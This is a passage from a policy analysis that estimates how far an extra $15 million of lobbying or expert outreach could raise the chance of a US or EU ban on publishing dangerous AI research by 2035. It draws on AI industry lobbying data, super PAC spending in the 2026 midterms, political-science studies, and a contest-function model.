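LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, found that the 23 biggest technology companies and associations in the EU register declare a combined €73 million a year on lobbying, 58% more than in 2020. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives a total of about €151 million for the whole industry. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to campaigners cited in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Companies report their own budgets, and officials check few of them. LobbyControl suspects that some large companies declare too little, and it found at least 16 other entries that looked implausibly high.

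### The 2026 midterm campaigns

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

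The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither network is known to have campaigned on the publication of research.

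Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the loss isn't clear evidence that voters rejected regulation.

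The general election went badly for both networks, though each spent little on close races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The technology writer Molly White reports mixed results for Public First in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). It spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, but an Alabama candidate it had supported with $960,000 in the primary lost the general election.

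A network's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the network can raise it by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups modelled themselves on, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Most of the visible money for stronger AI rules comes from Anthropic, an AI company. It gave $40 million in two donations to the non-profit Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. Critics suspect a commercial motive. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

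Groups without a large company behind them spent far less. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina, who lost. There appears to be no reliable total for what independent safety groups spend on lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, one of these groups, wrote in *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that people working on AI harms had far less money than the technology companies.

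### How much could concern publication

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports of their total lobbying spending and the issues and bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to break the total down by issue or bill. If Microsoft spends $2.5 million in a quarter and lists AI, tax and cloud contracts, outsiders can't tell how much went on AI. The Center for AI Policy ran into this problem when it tried to interpret the nearly $20 million Microsoft spent on lobbying in 2023 and 2024.

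The reports also omit advertising aimed at the public and grants to think tanks. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client needn't register as lobbyists. Records of election spending are also incomplete, because "dark money" groups can pay for political campaigns without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms.

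The share of AI lobbying that concerns publication is therefore a guess. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, none known to be mainly about restricting the publication of research. If companies divided their spending evenly among those bills and spent as much on publication as on one bill, publication would account for about 1% of AI lobbying. Including part of the lobbying on export controls and open weights, which affect publication indirectly, might raise the share to 5%. If companies mostly ignored publication, the share could be 0.1%.

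The following amounts apply these assumed shares to the $130 million total for 2025. They are rough calculations, not measured spending.

| Assumed share | Amount per year | $15 million as a multiple of that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.13 million | 115 |
| 1% | $1.3 million | 12 |
| 5% | $6.5 million | 2.3 |

If campaigners for a ban spent the forecasting question's $15 million in one year, they would probably spend more than all sides in Washington now spend on the subject combined. If they spread it evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, they would spend about $1.7 million a year, still slightly more than the 1% estimate.

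Spending $15 million would stand out even more in Brussels. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about €13 million, more than Amazon or Microsoft declares for a year's lobbying on all subjects. But $15 million is only about 12% of what clients paid for AI lobbying in Washington in 2025, and Public First spent about as much on Bores alone. If a campaign for a ban alarmed the large AI companies, they could easily match it.

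The 2025 baseline is out of date because it predates the dispute over cryptography. US lobbying reports for the fourth quarter, due on 20 January 2027, may show which companies lobbied on the NSA's proposals but won't show how much each spent on them.

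## How far lobbying money moves the probability

Campaigners who spent $15 million lobbying for a publication ban would probably outspend everyone who now lobbies on the subject, but they might still achieve little. One question on Sempere's list is how much an extra $15 million would change the chance of a ban by 2035. No known study has measured this for a publication rule. The best substitutes are studies of other policies, mostly American, and their findings conflict on how much money matters.

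### Why the effect is hard to measure

Groups consider the odds before deciding where to spend, so simple comparisons between lobbied and unlobbied policies are misleading. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–2008 and recorded which policies each of four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) lobbied for or against.

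| Who lobbied | Policies | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

In the table, policies that only opponents lobbied on passed more often than policies that every coalition ignored. This is more likely because opponents don't bother to fight a policy that has no chance than because their lobbying helps it pass. Lobbying money can also look useless when a company spends heavily on a fight it is likely to lose, even if the money improved its chances.

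Opponents' spending can also hide the effect of lobbying money. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) found that groups commit resources partly in response to their rivals. If each side's money works but the effects cancel out, a researcher sees a lot of spending and no change in policy.

Much influence is also missing from lobbying data. The US disclosure law doesn't count testimony at public hearings, formal comments to agencies, or campaigns that ask citizens to contact Congress as lobbying. A group that spends most of its money on these can win while reporting little lobbying spending.

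Baumgartner (2008) argues in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* that existing policy already reflects past struggles, so wealthy groups may have won what they wanted years ago and now spend money only to keep it. If so, current spending may not predict *changes* in policy, even if money has shaped the law. AI publication fits this pattern well, since companies are mostly free to publish or withhold their research, which suits the ones with the largest lobbying budgets.

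### Energy policies and a climate bill

Kang tried to solve these problems by modeling how the four coalitions compete. Each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, knowing what the policy is worth to it and what its rivals are doing. Lobbying reports give only total spending, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit.

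In this model, lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.4). If one coalition alone spent $3 million supporting a policy that otherwise had no chance of passing, it would raise that chance from zero to 0.05%. Spending the same amount against a policy otherwise certain to pass would cut its chance by 1.2 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

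Lobbying still earned average returns of 137% to 152% because the policies were so valuable. The coal coalition spent about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on. The average policy was worth about $800 million to it, so raising the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $800,000.

The result depends on the assumption that companies spend the amount that is best for them. They spend very little per policy compared with what they stand to gain, which under this assumption implies that the money has little effect. If companies spend little for another reason, such as limited access to legislators, an extra dollar could achieve more than Kang estimated. The estimated policy values are at least plausible. The 27 policies that specified an amount of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy, authorised an average of $736 million, close to the model's estimate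 of $770 million for policies directly relevant to the renewables coalition.

Kang's figures also leave out lobbying that happens before a bill exists. In a post for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) notes that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda. No member of Congress is known to have introduced a bill to ban the publication of dangerous AI research, so a campaign for a ban would first have to get a bill written.

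A study of one climate bill found a much larger effect. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009, but its supporters gave up on it in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in those two years, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

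Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated that lobbying cut a climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They worked out which companies stood to gain or lose by comparing stock prices with a prediction market on the bill. If a company's shares tended to fall when traders thought the bill more likely to pass, investors expected the bill to hurt it. They then matched these gains and losses to lobbying records and used a model of competitive lobbying to estimate the bill's chance without the spending.

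EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that firms expected to gain from the climate bill outspent those expected to lose, but that the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. emLab, Meng's research group, adds that each additional dollar achieved less on both sides.

The 13-point estimate comes from one bill and a model, so it is less certain than it looks. Meng and Rode had records only for publicly traded companies, which accounted for about 86% of the spending, according to *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. They also couldn't separate the effects of lobbying from those of other events, such as the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster.

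The 13 points are what remained after the two sides' efforts partly cancelled out. Either side's money may have moved the odds by more, so dividing $700 million by 13 would not give a correct price per point.

The two studies also disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Most of the policies Kang studied never left committee, and the coalitions spent little on each. For a bill with a 55% chance of passing, Kang's formula would give a fall of about 2.4 points if one opposing coalition spent $300 million, and about 6 points if four coalitions split that sum equally. These estimates apply the formula far beyond the range of Kang's data. They are still less than half of 13 points, but many times larger than 0.05.

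### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner, Leech and three other political scientists drew a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed 315 people, and followed each issue for four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into "sides" and added up each side's resources.

The most common outcome was no change. Policy stayed the same on 68 issues after two years and on 58 after four. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the project's book by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, reports that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

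Leech and colleagues describe a well-funded campaign that failed. In 1999, telephone companies tried to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had a former White House counsel, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opposition. The House voted for abolition with only two members against, but the Senate had other priorities. Supporters made a last attempt by attaching the measure to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus was gone.

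Baumgartner found a somewhat larger effect of money after separating challengers of the status quo from its defenders. After two years, challengers at the 20th percentile of resources relative to their opponents had a 17% chance of success, compared with 32% for those at the 80th percentile. The difference disappeared after four years. Defenders' chances rose from 76% to 94% over the same range of resources.

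The government's position mattered more than lobbying money. If the administration actively opposed a change, advocates of the change succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 24% if it didn't. If the administration wanted the change, defenders of the status quo succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 88% otherwise. The NSA's interest in controlling some AI findings therefore probably helps supporters of a restriction more than $15 million in lobbying would, at least if the White House shares that interest.

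The evidence on powerful allies is somewhat inconsistent. The side with more high-level government allies won 45% of the time in the 2007 analysis, but 78% in Baumgartner's 2008 figures, which cover a slightly different set of issues. Each comparison includes only 23 to 31 issues, so classifying a few of them differently could change the result. The figure for lobbying spending is steadier, at 52% in both versions.

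The best-known study on the other side is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policies with the preferences of ordinary citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups, and concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the two studies and notes that the answer depends on how researchers measure influence. Gilens and Page counted how many powerful groups supported or opposed a policy, not how much they spent, and a new campaign can't buy the standing of those groups with $15 million.

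### Experiments and evidence from Brussels

Field experiments avoid the problem of groups choosing where to lobby, because researchers decide at random which legislators to contact. Daniel Bergan (2009) did this with an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire and found a substantial effect on how legislators voted. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports no effect in four experiments across two state legislatures.

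Political donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the local people attending as donors. But a meeting may not affect legislation, and the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

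These experiments mostly involve a few emails or meetings about ordinary bills. A ban on publishing research would involve national security and free speech, and legislators would hear about it from many other people. The experiments are better evidence that contact *can* work than of how much a $15 million campaign would achieve.

For the EU, the largest study is probably Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), which covers 56 policy proposals and 2,696 interest groups. Klüver used text analysis to compare what groups asked for in consultations with what the EU eventually did. Groups were more likely to succeed if their whole coalition supplied more information and had more citizen support and economic power. A group's own resources mattered much less.

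Information is the easiest of Klüver's three advantages for a donor to buy. Supporters of a ban would lack economic power, meaning control over jobs and investment, unless the large AI companies joined them. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) later studied 70 proposals and found that business groups did worse than citizen groups overall. So company opposition wouldn't necessarily defeat a campaign for a ban in Brussels. But both studies cover only laws that the Commission had decided to propose, and it hasn't proposed a ban on AI papers.

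### Lobbying the agencies

A US restriction on publication is more likely to come from an agency than from Congress, and agencies seem to respond to different influences than Congress does. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other groups wanted.

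Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) found a similar pattern at the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. Across more than 1,500 rules, lobbying the office was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. These studies don't prove that lobbying caused the changes, because companies may comment on rules that officials already expect to revise.

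Newer work suggests that some of the influence is hidden. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared corporate donations to non-profits with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Soon after receiving a company's donation, a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and in similar language. When these non-profits commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

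One case comes close to regulating the publication of AI research. In May 2015 BIS proposed a licence requirement for "intrusion software" and related technology. Security researchers and companies objected that the rule would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and dropped that version. The US then renegotiated with its Wassenaar Arrangement partners and in December 2017 obtained exemptions for people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks. BIS issued a narrower rule in 2021.

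The objectors delayed a control by six years and protected much of the research it would have covered, but they didn't prevent it. They were defending existing practice and had the support of large companies. A campaign for a restriction would have neither advantage, but it could find officials who already wanted the restriction. Because BIS can issue a rule without first taking public comments, opponents might learn of it only when it took effect.

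### Working out the $15 million

A contest function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what both sides spend. A simple version is:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here p is the chance that supporters win, x is their spending, y is their opponents' spending, and r is how strongly spending affects the outcome. If r is 0, spending has no effect and each side has a 50% chance of winning. If r is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent has a two-in-three chance.

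The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which equal (x/y)^r. If supporters add $15 million and nothing else changes, their odds are multiplied by ((x + 15)/x)^r, with x in millions of dollars.

Suppose supporters of a US ban are already due to spend $20 million by 2035, and the chance of a ban is 20%, the middle of the 10–30% range estimated earlier. The odds are then 0.25. An extra $15 million would multiply the supporters' spending by 1.75.

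- If r is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.75^0.5, or 1.32, to 0.331. The chance of a ban rises to about 25%.
- If r is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 1.75^0.05, or 1.028, to 0.257. The chance rises to about 20.5%.

The starting chance determines y. If supporters spend $20 million and have a 20% chance, y must be $20 million × 4^(1/r). This is $320 million if r is 0.5, which large companies could conceivably spend. If r is 0.05, it is about $22 quintillion, or roughly 200,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. So y has to represent everything that works against a ban, including opponents' money, the First Amendment, the many stages at which a bill can fail, and officials' preference for other measures.

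A second version of the formula separates these obstacles from the opponents' money:

p = x^r / (x^r + k × z^r)

Here z is what opponents actually spend, and k is the strength of everything else. If both sides spend $20 million and the chance is 20%, k is 4. The extra $15 million has the same effect as before if opponents don't respond.

The effect of extra lobbying money also depends on how much supporters would spend anyway. The table shows how many percentage points an extra $15 million adds to a 20% chance.

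| How strongly money counts | Supporters already spend $5 million | $20 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| r = 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| r = 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| r = 0.5 | 13.3 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The left-hand column may be closer to the present, because organisations seem to spend so little on this subject. But the formula is least reliable there. If supporters spent nothing, it would put their chance of success at zero, although a government could adopt a ban that nobody had lobbied for.

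Under the formula, each additional $15 million raises the probability by less than the one before, so no single figure holds for every $15 million. If r is 0.5, the first $15 million adds 4.9 percentage points and the next adds 3.5. To raise the probability from 20% to 30%, supporters would need to spend another $39 million if r is 0.5 and $276 million if r is 0.2. If r is 0.05, they would need nearly $1 trillion, so in practice they couldn't do it with money alone.

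### Which values of r the studies support

None of the studies estimated r for this formula, but their results can be converted into rough values.

Kang's results suggest that r is close to zero. In Kang's formula, if one coalition spent $15 million supporting a policy with a 20% chance and no one else spent anything, the chance would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. For the contest function to give the same rise with $20 million already spent, r would have to be about 0.007. The exponent in Kang's formula, estimated at 0.29, is not equivalent to r, because Kang multiplies the spending term by a very small weight.

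The 98 issues allow a wider range. If the richer side typically spent three times as much as the poorer one, a win rate of 52% implies that r is about 0.07. But Baumgartner's figure comes from only 58 issues, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 41% to 63%, and at 63% r would be almost 0.5. The results for challengers give another estimate. If the well-resourced challengers had 10 to 100 times the relative resources of the poor ones, the rise from 17% to 32% implies an r of 0.18 to 0.36. The lack of any difference after four years implies an r near zero.

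Meng and Rode's result doesn't fit the simple formula, because the side that spent more lost ground. It can fit the second version, in which one side's money can have more effect than the other's, but it is still hard to reconcile with a very small r. For lobbying to lower the probability from 55% to 42%, opponents' spending would have to be 2.8 times as effective as supporters' if r is 0.5, but nearly 190 times as effective if r is 0.1.

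An r between 0.01 and 0.2 seems the most reasonable for a campaign in favour of a ban. An r of 0.5 is possible, but only on the most generous reading of Baumgartner's data. It is more plausible for a campaign to *stop* a ban, because Kang found that opponents' money works better, as did Meng and Rode. Kang also tried a different formula in which this advantage disappeared, so its size is uncertain.

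### Opponents' replies, shocks and timing

The calculations so far assume that opponents do nothing, which is unlikely. In the second version of the formula, if opponents match the extra $15 million, the chance goes back to 20%. If they add only $5 million and r is 0.5, the chance rises to about 23% instead of 25%. A campaign could even lower the chance of a ban by drawing attention to it. The largest AI companies could easily match the money, though some of them might support a ban that hurt their competitors.

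Sudden events may matter more than steady lobbying. Of the 493 energy policies in Kang's data that failed, members of Congress reintroduced 170 over the next four years, but Congress enacted only two. Both were measures to prevent oil spills, written before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 and passed after it.

Money spent before a crisis could therefore be useful even if it seems to achieve nothing for years. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident involving published AI research by 2035, and a 40% chance that the US adopts a ban if such an incident happens. Together these give the starting 20%. If $15 million spent on drafting a law and briefing officials raised the 40% to 42%, the overall chance would rise by one percentage point, to 21%.

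Nine years is also much longer than most studies cover. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) argues that patience is the key to lobbying and quotes the 98-issue study's finding that the "passage of time increases the odds of policy change". Of the 68 issues on which nothing had happened after two years, ten had a policy change in the next two, a far higher rate than Kang's two out of 493. Much of the gap is due to sampling. Baumgartner and his colleagues chose issues that lobbyists were already working on, while Kang included every relevant energy provision that anyone had introduced. A publication ban would start out like the provisions in Kang's sample, and a campaign would first have to get lobbyists working on it.

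Lobbying may also change when a rule arrives rather than whether it does. If the chance of a ban is 2.5% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 20% by the end of 2035. A campaign that brought every possible ban forward by six months would raise that to 21%, even if it didn't change whether a ban eventually passed.

Much lobbying is also about the content of a rule. Companies might spend millions to limit a ban to working attacks on encryption, or to get an exemption for universities. The forecasting question would resolve yes either way, so the money would appear to have had no effect, although the difference would matter a great deal to researchers. Opponents may prefer negotiating exemptions to fighting the whole ban, which could make a narrow ban easier to pass.

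### Paying lobbyists or persuading AI experts

The list has a separate question about spending $15 million to build support for a ban among AI experts. That money would pay for meetings, fellowships, research on which findings are dangerous, and perhaps a trial of prepublication review. In the second version of the formula, the spending would mainly reduce k, the strength of the obstacles, because officials would find it harder to dismiss a ban that leading researchers wanted. Cutting k from 4 to 3.8 would raise the chance of a US ban from 20% to 20.8%, and cutting k to 3.5 would raise it to 22.2%.

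Expert evidence can change policy cheaply in the right conditions. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Most invited mayors didn't attend, so the average effect of an invitation was much smaller. But reminder letters are cheap, lawful, uncontroversial and clearly supported by the research, and none of this is true of a publication ban.

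Researchers' support for a ban would be especially persuasive because they would be accepting limits on their own work. It would also be hard to win, since most AI researchers in the 2019 survey backed review by research institutions rather than by a government, and the Public Cryptography Study Group preferred a voluntary system to a compulsory one. If $15 million led AI experts to prefer a voluntary system too, officials might decide that a ban was unnecessary, making one less likely.

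Paying for support too openly is risky. The telephone companies recruited consumer groups to their campaign, and one member of the coalition told Leech and colleagues that the public case couldn't be "transparently thin". AI experts funded by a campaign for a ban would face the same suspicion. Research on corporate donations suggests that hidden funding might work better, but it would mislead officials and could badly damage the cause if it came out.

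Direct lobbying works better than persuading experts if officials already want a rule and need a draft, a sponsor or a few votes. If officials are undecided, they will ask researchers whether a ban is workable, so persuading experts works better. In the US, lobbyists could support the NSA's drafts, but these cover only code-breaking. A broader ban has no obvious sponsor, so expert opinion would probably matter more than lobbying. Expert opinion would probably also matter more in the EU, because the Commission would consult researchers before proposing a law.

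### Ranges for the US and the EU

The ranges below are this report's own judgements, not published forecasts or measured results. They show by how many percentage points the first extra $15 million of lobbying money would change the chance of a ban by the end of 2035. The starting chances are 20% for the US and 7% for the EU, near the middle of the earlier ranges.

| Government | Direct lobbying | Best guess for direct lobbying | Building support among AI experts |
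|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.1 to 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 3 |
| EU | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 to 1.5 |

The ranges for direct lobbying come mainly from values of r between 0.01 and 0.2, with $20 million of existing support. The chance rises by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the US and by 0.04 to 0.8 points in the EU, where the rise is smaller because the same change in the odds adds fewer points when the starting chance is low. The effect could be smaller than this because opponents would respond, or larger if supporters would otherwise spend very little. The best guesses use an r of 0.05.

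The estimates for expert support are wider because there is less evidence, and they extend below zero because experts might settle on voluntary review instead. Their upper ends are higher because a shift in scientific opinion could influence many officials at once, and companies would find it difficult to offset that with money.

Direct lobbying would change the US probability by 5 points or more only if r were high and opponents hardly responded. That could happen if the large AI companies supported a ban, but then their support would probably matter more than the $15 million.
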